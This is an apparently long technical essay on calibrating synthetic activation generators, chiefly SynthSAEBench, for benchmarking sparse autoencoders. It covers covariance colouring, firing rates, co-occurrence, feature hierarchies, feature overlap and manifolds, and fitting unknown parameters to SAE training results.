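Here $Q$ is any rotation. Whitening makes the covariance the identity matrix, and the rotation doesn't change it. The last step turns it into $E_r\Lambda_rE_r^\top$, the covariance of the real activations. This procedure works for any generator whose samples vary in all dimensions, so a generator with any planted dictionary can be made to match the real mean and covariance exactly. Estimating the generator's covariance also takes many samples, because whitening divides by the square roots of its eigenvalues and so magnifies errors in the smallest ones. Sarawatula and Klindt add a small constant to each eigenvalue for stability, which makes the match slightly inexact.

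The transformed samples still follow a sparse linear model. Each planted direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ becomes $T\mathbf{d}_i$, which the experimenter rescales to length one, multiplying the coefficient by $\|T\mathbf{d}_i\|$ to compensate. The transformation changes the angles between the directions, but every feature still fires on the same samples, so L0, firing rates and co-firing stay the same.

Suppose a generator has two orthogonal features of variance 1, and the real covariance has variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. With $Q$ set to the identity, $T$ stretches the horizontal axis by three. If the planted features lie along the axes, they stay orthogonal and end up with variances of 9 and 1. If they lie at 45 degrees above and below the horizontal, their new directions are proportional to $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8. Both versions match the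 real covariance exactly, and the difference between them amounts to a choice of $Q$. The experimenter has to score the SAE against the new directions, because in the second version an SAE that recovered both features perfectly would get an MCC of only 0.894 against the old ones.

Colouring can greatly increase the overlap between directions in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04. If colouring gives a nearly white generator a spectrum proportional to $1/k$, the typical cosine rises to about 0.18, the same as for random directions in 32 dimensions. SynthSAEBench has a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15, so after this colouring a typical pair would overlap more than nearest neighbours do now.

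More overlap can lower the score and distort comparisons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With more overlap, most SAE designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, explained more of it, but their MCC and F1 fell. Colouring could produce the same divergence. A reader who saw only the final score might then attribute the effect to the real model's spectrum when it came from the experimenter's arbitrary choice of rotation.

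Experiments that remove covariance structure by whitening also suggest that it affects what an SAE learns. Sarawatula and Klindt mixed two sparse sources through a random two-by-two dictionary and scored every possible pair of learned directions. The sparsest pairs were the ones closest to the planted directions only after whitening. Whitening can make overlapping directions orthogonal when there are as many features as dimensions, but not when a dictionary has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The benefit was more modest on real activations. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from 0.754 to 0.809 but lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794, with no significant change on two tests of how well latents separate concepts. Whitening would improve little on data from a generator that is already nearly white.

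A better transformation would not avoid the side effect. For independent features, the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance equal those of the matrix with entries $\sqrt{v_iv_j}\,\mathbf{d}_i^\top\mathbf{d}_j$, which contains only the features' variances and overlaps, so the spectrum cannot change while both stay fixed. Colouring changes the overlaps and strengths but not the firings. An experimenter who wants to keep the planted angles has to get the spectrum from the features' frequencies, strengths or co-firing, none of which can be determined from the covariance.

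## Fitting firing rates and co-occurrence

Firing rates and co-occurrence are harder to measure than norms, means and covariances because a raw activation is nonzero in almost every coordinate and doesn't show which features are present. Counting firings requires a list of feature directions, a method for finding each direction's coefficient when thousands of directions overlap, and a threshold above which a coefficient counts as a firing. Different choices of these give different counts on the same activations.

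Firing rates and co-occurrence can determine whether a method works at all. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on planted features with equal and with long-tailed firing rates. TopK recovered the directions almost perfectly, but only with equal rates. Three other designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that a unit reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as the feature does. The algorithm in the paper's earlier version (2025) recovers all $n$ features only if a measure of their co-occurrence stays below $1/\sqrt n$, which would be 1/128 for the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench.

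### The SynthSAEBench sampler

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin each sample by drawing one Gaussian number $g_i$ per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate $p_i$:

$$z_i=1\ \text{ if }\ g_i>\tau_i,\qquad \tau_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a rate of 10% the threshold is 1.28, because a standard Gaussian number exceeds 1.28 a tenth of the time. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula. Its advantage is that the thresholds alone fix the rates, so the experimenter can change the correlations without disturbing them. With all correlations at zero, the features fire independently. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this simpler case, with one rate shared by all features, so that its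 data satisfy the assumptions of its theorems exactly.

A full table of correlations for 16,384 features would have 134 million distinct entries. The sampler replaces it with 25 shared factors:

$$g_i=\sum_{k=1}^{25}F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k+\sqrt{\delta_i}\;\eta_i .$$

For each sample, the generator draws the 25 numbers $\epsilon_k$ once for all features and a separate number $\eta_i$ for each feature. Two features are correlated to the extent that they depend on the same factors, with correlation $\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$. The weight $\delta_i=1-\sum_k F_{ik}^2$ keeps the variance of $g_i$ at one. This method requires storing 409,600 numbers instead of 134 million.

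The entries of $F$ are random, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each product $F_{ik}F_{jk}$ therefore has a typical size of 0.01, and 25 such products of random sign add up to about $0.01\times\sqrt{25}=0.05$. Nobody measured this value on a model. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the generator's code, also describes a tool for small generators. Its example uses correlations with magnitudes between 0.3 and 0.8, 70% of them positive, and the documentation cites no measurement for these values.

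Correlations cannot express strict rules. If "dog" may fire only when "animal" does, their Gaussian numbers need a correlation of 1. "Bird" would need the same correlation with "animal", and then all three numbers would be identical. Two features that never fire together need a correlation of −1, and three features cannot all have that correlation with one another. The sampler therefore imposes these rules after the thresholding. It sets the coefficient of a child feature, such as "dog", to zero wherever its parent, "animal", does not fire. If several children of one parent would fire, it keeps one at random and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength relative to the parent's mean, so that "dog" fires more strongly when "animal" does.

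### Rates that the hierarchy cannot deliver

Silencing a child feature whenever its parent is off lowers the child's firing rate. If "animal" should fire on 40% of samples and its child "dog" on 10%, drawing "dog" independently at 10% would leave it firing on only 4%. The sampler corrects for this by dividing the child's target rate by the parent's. It draws "dog" at 25%, so after silencing, "dog" fires on 10% of samples.

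Mutual exclusion removes more firings. Suppose "bird" should also fire on 10% of samples, under the same parent. When both features would fire, the sampler drops one, so each fires on only 8.75% of samples. To correct for this, the sampler multiplies each feature's drawing rate by one plus its siblings' combined share of the parent's firings, here 1.25. This raises the rate to 10.5%, slightly too high, because a feature is dropped in only half of the cases where both would fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate and report that it brings the rates substantially closer to their targets.

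However, no correction can reach some targets. With exclusion, an active parent has at most one active child, so the children's rates cannot add up to more than the parent's. SynthSAEBench assigns rates that break this limit. They follow a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-0.5}$ for the $i$-th most common feature, stretched to run from 0.4 to 0.0005. The sampler gives the highest rates to the roots of the 128 trees, the next highest to their children, and so on. In a pure power law with this exponent, each child of a feature well down the list has about half its parent's rate. Each parent has four children, so their rates add up to about twice the parent's.

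The table adds up the rates by level, on the assumption that the sampler stretches the power law linearly.

| Level | Features | Average active, from the specified rates | Highest average that exclusion allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Children | 512 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 16.0 | 8.2 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
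| All | 16,384 | 59 | 37 |

The specified rates add up to 59 active features per sample, but the benchmark's published average is 34, just below the ceiling of 37. On average, the 8,192 features at the bottom of the trees can fire at no more than 40% of their specified rates. Decode Research warns that it may be impossible to compensate fully for this shortfall, especially when child features are mutually exclusive.

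To calibrate the generator, the experimenter therefore has to count firing rates in the finished samples rather than read them from the settings. The sampler accepts any list of rates, so rates measured in a real model could replace the power law, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify by the power-law frequencies of concepts in natural data. But if the measured rates of four siblings add up to more than their parent's, the assumed tree is wrong for those features, and adjusting the sampler won't help.

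### Fitting one pair

Suppose two features each fire on 10% of tokens and fire together on 3%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Both thresholds are 1.28, so the experimenter looks for the correlation $\rho$ at which two standard Gaussian variables both exceed 1.28 on 3% of draws. There is no simple formula for $\rho$, but the joint probability rises with it, so a computer can find the right value by numerical search.

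| Gaussian correlation | Both features fire |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 0.22 | 1.8% |
| 0.46 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The required Gaussian correlation is about 0.46. An experimenter could easily make the mistake of entering the ordinary correlation between the two on-off firing records instead, which is $(0.03-0.01)/(0.1\times0.9)=0.22$. The row for 0.22 shows that this would produce barely two fifths of the intended excess over chance.

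SynthSAEBench's typical correlation of 0.05 raises the joint rate of such a pair only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Probably none of the benchmark's 134 million pairs reaches a correlation of 0.46, nine times the typical size, before the hierarchy rules apply. Strong co-occurrence in this benchmark comes almost entirely from the trees. The common features include no pair like "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together though neither implies the other.

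The same correlation has a larger effect on rare features. If two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, a correlation of 0.05 makes them coincide 1.7 times as often as chance, and a correlation of 0.11 makes them coincide three times as often. An experimenter therefore has to fit each pair at its own firing rates, because no single correlation produces "three times chance" across the whole dictionary.

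Fitting many pairs raises two further difficulties. First, correlations fitted separately can be inconsistent. For example, if $A$ and $C$ each have a correlation of 0.9 with $B$, they cannot be uncorrelated with each other. The experimenter must then use the closest consistent set, and having only 25 factors makes the match less exact. Second, co-occurrence counts are unreliable for rare features. Two independent features that each fire on 0.05% of tokens fire together on one token in 4 million. Observing 100 such coincidences, enough for an error of about 10%, takes 400 million tokens, twice the recommended training set for SynthSAEBench.

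### Sources of target statistics

The target rates and co-occurrences can come from the latents of a trained SAE, from counts on text, or from an assumed hierarchy.

Latents have the advantage of responding to the model's own activations, and thousands of them are available. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measured firing rates of TopK latents over 100 million tokens of web text, and took the rates of another set of SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, from a public database. The paper calls latents dense if they fire on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that dense latents represent real features. Under SynthSAEBench's power law, 15 features exceed that threshold. A generator can also use statistics other than firing rates from an SAE. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents* builds artificial activations out of latents, with the sparsity, strengths and pairwise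 cosines found in real activations.

Firing rates and co-occurrence can also be estimated from counts on text, which don't depend on an SAE. Annotators can label passages as French or as mentioning a dog, and a program can count words. Either way, the experimenter has to assume that the model has a feature for each label or word, and that the feature fires where the label applies or the word appears. The model may have no such feature, or several. A feature for French may also fire on every token of a French passage, or only on tokens where the language affects the next word.

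A dictionary or taxonomy can supply a hierarchy, for example that every dog is an animal, but not how often each feature fires or whether siblings exclude each other in a model. An animal is never both a dog and a bird, but a sentence can mention both, and a token in that sentence may well activate both features. SynthSAEBench does not let any siblings fire together. Its trees are also more regular than any taxonomy of real concepts would be, with four children for every parent down to the third level.

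### Bag-of-words superposition

Prieto and colleagues have gone furthest in taking co-occurrence from text. Each of their samples marks which of 10,000 frequent words, excluding common function words, occur in a block of 20 records (lines or paragraphs) from the Wikipedia corpus WikiText-103. There are 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. The total is about the number of records in the corpus, so neighbouring blocks must overlap heavily. Without overlap, there would be only about 90,000 blocks, so co-occurrence counts for rare words are less precise than the sample size suggests.

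Their autoencoder compresses each list of zeros and ones, $\mathbf f$, into $m$ dimensions. Word $i$ has a direction $\mathbf w_i$ in the compressed space, and its reconstructed value is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $b_i$ is a bias. The sum over other words is the *interference*. In the usual account of superposition, it is noise. The network keeps it small by spreading the directions apart, and a negative bias together with the ReLU removes what is left.

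Prieto and colleagues found that interference between correlated features can be constructive, moving the reconstruction towards the right value. In the smallest case, two words always occur together and share a single dimension. If both words have a direction of length $1/\sqrt2$ pointing the same way, each contributes ½ to its own reconstruction and ½ to the other's, so both values come out at exactly 1. If one word occurred alone, the network would give both a value of ½, but that never happens in this data. In general, when the features vary along no more than $m$ dimensions, a linear autoencoder can make the interference proportional to the correct value for every feature.

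Sharing directions also needs smaller weights. If each of $d$ words has its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to $d$, whereas in the shared solution they add up to only $m$. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing, and so does having few dimensions. In a test with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, an arrangement already known from uncorrelated features.

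On the Wikipedia data, the autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in context, but close to zero when each was the only word in the sample. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. The autoencoder reconstructed "Christmas" at only 0.2 of its correct value when it appeared alone, and closer to 1 when "December" and other co-occurring words were present. When those words occurred without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal, so the same word showed both helpful interference and the filtering of harmful interference.

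The 12 month names lay in a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98 although none of their directions were at right angles. In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words at an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Words with related meanings clustered strongly in 200 dimensions, but more weakly in 800 unless training included weight decay. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, ended up in the right cluster. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters on a second corpus, OpenWebText, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also found them in a small transformer trained to list the words seen so far.

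SynthSAEBench draws its correlations and its directions independently of each other, so a pair of features that often fires together is no more likely to have overlapping directions than any other pair. In the bag-of-words autoencoders, features that often fire together have directions with positive inner products. If language models behave the same way, a generator can match every firing rate and every co-occurrence and still have the wrong interference, with noise where the real model has useful overlap.

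Related features can lie close together even if they don't co-occur more often than other features, so an experimenter can't infer co-occurrence from the angles alone. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data in which no two cities co-occurred more than others. The network still arranged the cities like a map, because the task required their coordinates. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

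Co-occurrence in the word data also depends on block length. Longer blocks contain more of the chosen words and need fewer dimensions to cover 95% of the variance. The choice of 20 records per block has no basis in how language models work, since the activation at a single token may reflect the last few words or a whole document. Prieto and colleagues call their setting intentionally simple and suggest that future work could use it to evaluate SAEs. For a generator, the word data are a good source of realistic co-occurrence patterns, including pairs that a tree cannot represent, such as months, but a weaker source of actual firing rates.

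### How SAE errors enter the counts

Of these sources, only latents are measured from the model itself, but a generator fitted to them reproduces the SAE's errors. The clearest example is the total firing rate, which for a TopK SAE is $k$ on any model and any layer. A generator calibrated to that SAE's firing rates would therefore have an L0 of $k$, a number the experimenter chose before looking at the data.

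A wrong $k$ also changes what the latents represent. The smallest generator in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) has five orthogonal features, each firing on 40% of samples, so two are active on average. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they gained a negative component instead.

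When an SAE's L0 is too low, mixing correlated features reduces its training loss, because an active latent can then partly reconstruct features whose own latents are inactive. On data from a generator with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5, but many latents were still correct at 18.

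Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. Latents that mix features overlap more, so the average absolute cosine between latent directions should be lowest at the true L0, as it was in their artificial data. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, simple classifiers built on the latents performed best at the L0 this method chose. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, generators calibrated to those SAEs would be too sparse.

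Choosing the L0 by performance alone can mislead even when the ground truth is known. SynthSAEBench's recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, and about 25 of the benchmark's 4,096 most common features are active on average. But for the BatchTopK design, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25 (0.82 against 0.73), and they attribute such cases to absorption. The MCC was almost the same at both settings. An experimenter who picked the SAE with the best F1 and copied its firing rates would set the average number of active features a fifth too low.

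Absorption distorts co-occurrence more than it distorts firing rates. In the earlier animal and dog example, the "animal" latent fires on 30 samples instead of 40, a moderate error, but the joint count falls from 10 to zero. "Dog" implied "animal" among the planted features, yet a generator fitted to the latents would make the two mutually exclusive. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for cities in the USA that fails to fire on New York and Detroit because each has its own latent. Firing counts would therefore show the New York latent and the US cities latent as mutually exclusive, even though New York is a US city.

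Their paper identifies a second error, *feature hedging*, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents for the features. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the first, and the decoder's bias absorbed the average of the second. When the second feature could fire only with the first, the latent also learned a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the features tended not to fire together, the component of the second was negative. When the features were positively correlated but each could fire alone, a strong sparsity penalty prevented this mixing, but a weak one didn't.

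The effect of mixing on counts depends on the firing cut-off. If a latent for feature $A$ contains a quarter as much of feature $B$, it responds to $B$ alone at about a quarter of its usual strength. With a low cut-off, that response counts as a firing, so the recount records $A$ and $B$ as co-occurring when only $B$ was present. A negative component of $B$ can stop the latent from firing when both features are present. Mixing should therefore tend to exaggerate the correlations that caused it, both positive and negative, whereas absorption can reverse them.

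Changing the width of the SAE doesn't solve this, because absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower. To measure hedging on Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions compared with random directions. Narrow SAEs had much more hedging, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents.

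### Correcting the counts by planting and recounting

An experimenter can estimate these errors on a generator, where the true counts are known. They set the generator's firing rates and co-occurrences, train the same kind of SAE as on the real model, and compare the counts from its latents with the true counts. The difference is the SAE's counting bias, which they can then use to correct the counts from the real model.

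For firing rates, the precision and recall that a benchmark already computes are enough:

$$\text{rate of the latent}=\text{rate of the feature}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} .$$

The "animal" latent has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 1, so it fires three quarters as often as its feature. In SynthSAEBench, recall rises and precision falls as the SAE's L0 increases, so latents tend to fire too rarely at low L0 and too often at high L0.

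Fitting co-occurrence requires a new count for each pair and more than one planted joint rate. Suppose pairs planted at joint rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4% give recounts of 0.8, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6%. A real pair with similar firing rates and a recount of 1.9% would have an estimated true joint rate of 3%. The experimenter plants 3%, trains again, and checks whether the new recount matches the real pair's.

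This works only if different planted values lead to different recounts. Absorption violates this condition because a child feature that always fires with its parent can give a joint count of zero, as can two features that never fire together. A zero from the real model could therefore mean either. Prior knowledge about the two latents may show which explanation is right for dogs and animals, but not for latents that nobody can interpret.

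The correction also assumes that the SAE makes the same errors on the real model as on the generator. Those errors depend on the number of features, the angles between them, their strengths and their hierarchy, all of which the experimenter has to set before measuring the bias. If the generator has 16,384 features and the model has a million, the SAE on the real model has far fewer latents per feature and should hedge more, so the correction will be too small. Features without a latent contribute nothing to the recount. With 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of SynthSAEBench's features have no latent, and nobody knows how many features lack one on a real model.

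An experimenter can check some of the corrected counts against word counts in the text. For example, they could compare how often "December" and "Christmas" occur near each other with the corrected joint rate of the latents that respond to them. A large disagreement would indicate that the correction failed for that pair or that the model's features do not track the words.

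## Setting the number, overlap and geometry of features

To correct co-occurrence counts by planting and recounting, an experimenter must first choose the number of features and the angles between them. Nobody can measure either on a language model. Theory doesn't determine the number because, as Shi and colleagues explain, a layer's capacity depends on the decoder, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error. For example, a decoder that searches for a sparse solution can work with a much narrower layer than a single linear map needs.

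Planting a realistically large number of features is also impractical. A billion directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b would take 2.3 trillion numbers, almost a thousand times as many as the model has parameters. Sampling slows down at much smaller feature counts. SynthSAEBench generates 300,000 samples per second with 16,384 features but only 7,000 with a million, so the recommended 200 million samples would take eight hours instead of eleven minutes.

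### Overlap in place of a feature count

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore match how crowded the space is instead of how many features it holds. Their measure is the *mean maximum cosine similarity*. For each feature, it takes the largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and then averages over all features:

$$\rho_{\text{mm}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\neq i}\big|\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j\big| .$$

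It is 0 if all directions are at right angles, and 1 if every direction has an exact duplicate or an exact opposite.

For random directions, the expected value follows from $N$ and $D$. The cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt D$, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds $x$ falls roughly as $e^{-Dx^2/2}$. The largest of $N$ such cosines lies near the point where this chance is $1/N$, which gives

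$$\rho_{\text{mm}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}} .$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso omit the 2 from this approximation. For their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, $\ln N$ is 9.70, so the printed formula gives 0.11 and the corrected one gives 0.16. Their exact expression, which raises the cumulative distribution of a single squared cosine to the power $N-1$, gives 0.15, the value they report for the benchmark. They also use the exact expression for the comparison with language models, so the omission does not affect that comparison.

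In that comparison, they estimate that the benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma-2-2b. The exact expression gives an overlap of 0.14 for a billion features in 2,000 dimensions and 0.13 in the model's actual 2,304. Both values are close to the benchmark's 0.15, but reaching 0.15 in 2,304 dimensions would take about a trillion random directions. Overlap grows so slowly with the number of features that a 0.01 error in overlap changes the implied number more than twentyfold. Overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions. Even ten trillion features would have an overlap below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions, so by this measure SynthSAEBench is more crowded than a large language model is likely to be.

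The calculation assumes random directions. With as many features as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the best possible arrangement would overlap much less, although they argue that it would overlap about as much. Mathematicians can place 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions so that no absolute cosine exceeds 1/32 (about 0.03), while the same number of random directions would have a mean maximum of about 0.15.

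Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 language models. The latents overlapped more than random directions would, with substantially higher cosines between nearest neighbours. If a network can pack its features more loosely or more tightly than chance, we can't infer how many it has from how much they overlap.

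### What equal overlap leaves different

The mean maximum depends only on each feature's nearest neighbour. The table compares the benchmark with a billion random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, assuming an average of 34 active features per sample in both.

| | SynthSAEBench | A billion features in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Typical cosine of a random pair | 0.036 | 0.021 |
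| Typical interference from 34 active features, relative to one coefficient | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Firings of an average feature in 200 million samples | 415,000 | 7 |
| Planted features per latent, for an SAE with 4,096 latents | 4 | 244,000 |

The typical size of the interference is $\sqrt{34/D}$ times a coefficient. It depends on the number of dimensions and active features, but not on the total number of features. Interference makes the benchmark harder than the imagined model. However, the benchmark's features are much easier to learn, because an average planted feature fires hundreds of thousands of times during training, and an SAE could hardly learn a feature that fires seven times.

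Choi and colleagues' results confirm that overlap cannot substitute for the number of features. When they quadrupled the number of planted directions, their TopK SAE went from almost perfect recovery to almost none. Yet for random directions, quadrupling the number raises the mean maximum cosine only from about 0.135 to 0.147.

### Directions that carry meaning

Overlap also doesn't show which features are close together. Suppose a generator places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, in calendar order. Swapping the directions of Tuesday and Friday breaks the order but doesn't change the mean maximum cosine. Replacing seven random directions in SynthSAEBench with the whole circle would raise its mean maximum cosine by only about 0.0003.

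*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues from findings of this kind that the positions of feature directions carry information the model uses. He imagines explaining a model's activations to someone by listing every feature and the inputs on which it fires, then telling them to give each feature a direction from any random, nearly orthogonal set. The listener could build a copy of the activations with the right features firing on the right inputs, but Mendel argues that the model could not use it as well as the original. The directions for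 the weekdays, for example, are in order as well as close together. Two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show rich structure, whereas random positions would produce a shapeless cloud. When a wider SAE splits a latent into several more specific ones, their directions stay related.

The imagined copy closely resembles what SynthSAEBench generates, because both use random directions. Even if calibration matched every firing statistic perfectly, it would still produce the kind of copy Mendel considers inadequate.

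A complete table of cosines between features determines everything about their arrangement except its overall rotation. One reader made this claim about pairwise correlations and objected that the circles might simply be correlations. But a table of how often features fire together does not determine their arrangement in this way, and that is the table experimenters fit when calibrating. In the comments on Mendel's post, one of the circle study's authors reported that grouping latents by cosine led to the circles, while grouping them by how often they fired together produced no interesting clusters.

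The same comment gives a reason to doubt that such shapes are common. The authors inspected plots of 500 clusters of GPT-2 latents and about 2,000 clusters of Mistral 7B latents. Most showed nothing obviously interesting, and in Mistral 7B only the weekdays and months stood out. Mendel thinks that researchers noticed circles because they already knew to look for them, in which case other shapes could be common but unrecognised. In either case, an experimenter still doesn't know how many circles to plant.

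Some evidence suggests that random directions behave differently from learned ones. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) developed a method for dividing an SAE's error into parts with different causes, and tested it on artificial activations built from the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. When they added known amounts of two kinds of noise, the method's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method worked less well when they built the activations from random vectors instead. They suggest this is because the random vectors lacked the structure of SAE latents, although they did not isolate directions as the cause.

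### Features with more than one dimension

A circle also breaks the assumption that each feature has one direction. A feature that takes values along a curve or surface is called a *feature manifold*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to their generator but note that SAEs are hard to evaluate on such data.

In the weekday example, an SAE can reconstruct every point on the circle with only four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Their MCC against the seven planted weekday directions is 0.96, yet none of them stands for a single day, since three or four days activate each one.

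SAEs do learn solutions of this kind. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres of different dimensions, with the feature's strength either held constant or varied between 0.5 and 2. When the strength varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. When it was constant, the SAEs could keep improving by *tiling* the sphere with more latents, each covering a smaller patch. For some of the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents.

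Tiling could keep an SAE from learning rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents $L$ among the features. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i=L,$$

where $\ell_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, so their model leaves out absorption and superposition.

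For ordinary one-dimensional features, the loss of an SAE with $L$ latents is lowest when each of the $L$ most common features gets one latent. If the probability of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $L^{-\alpha}$. For manifolds whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when they get $n$ latents, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to $L$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$. If $\beta$ is smaller, most new latents go to common manifolds, the total loss falls as $L^{-\beta}$, and the number of discovered features grows only as $L^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In a simulation with one very common manifold and otherwise ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

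Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real models, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of real manifolds. Their strongest evidence against it is the early plateau with varying strengths, which they consider the more realistic case. Tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but few Gemma Scope latents had such neighbours. In one SAE, they checked the latents that had a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, and the neighbour was dead in every case.

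### Fitting the unknowns to SAE training results

An experimenter can also set the unmeasurable parameters using what economists call *indirect inference*. This means fitting a simple auxiliary model to both real and simulated data, then adjusting the simulator until the two fits agree. An SAE can serve as the auxiliary model even if its latents are not the true features, because it only has to respond to both kinds of data in the same way.

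Let $\theta$ stand for the unknowns, such as the number of features, their overlap and the share that lie on manifolds. The experimenter trains SAEs of several widths on real activations and records a list of results $\mathbf{s}_{\text{real}}$: the loss at each width, the share of dead latents and the sorted firing rates. They then generate samples with a trial value of $\theta$, train the same SAEs on them in the same way, and record $\mathbf{s}(\theta)$. The estimate is the value that brings the two lists closest together:

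$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \big\|\mathbf{s}(\theta)-\mathbf{s}_{\text{real}}\big\|^2 ,$$

with each result divided by its usual variation between training runs. Trying five values for each of three unknowns, with four SAEs per combination, takes 500 training runs. At SynthSAEBench's size, that is about six days on one H100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose something similar as future work. They would build generators on different hypotheses about how networks represent features and check which one reproduces the training behaviour seen on language models.

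Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) used an early version of this idea in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on planted features and on activations from a small six-layer transformer, on both over a grid of sparsity penalties and dictionary sizes. They compared the number of dead latents, how the losses changed across the grid, and how similar dictionaries of different sizes were. On the planted data, these measures indicated which settings recovered the features best. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) later reproduced the planted-data part.

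The transformer results looked quite different. For example, the SAEs had no dead latents even at the largest dictionary size. Sharkey and his colleagues reasoned that the plots should look alike if the planted data were a good model of the real data, and they planned to find out which changes to the planted data would make the plots more similar. Their candidates included more features per dimension, stronger correlations, more unequal firing rates, background noise, and directions that vary slightly from sample to sample.

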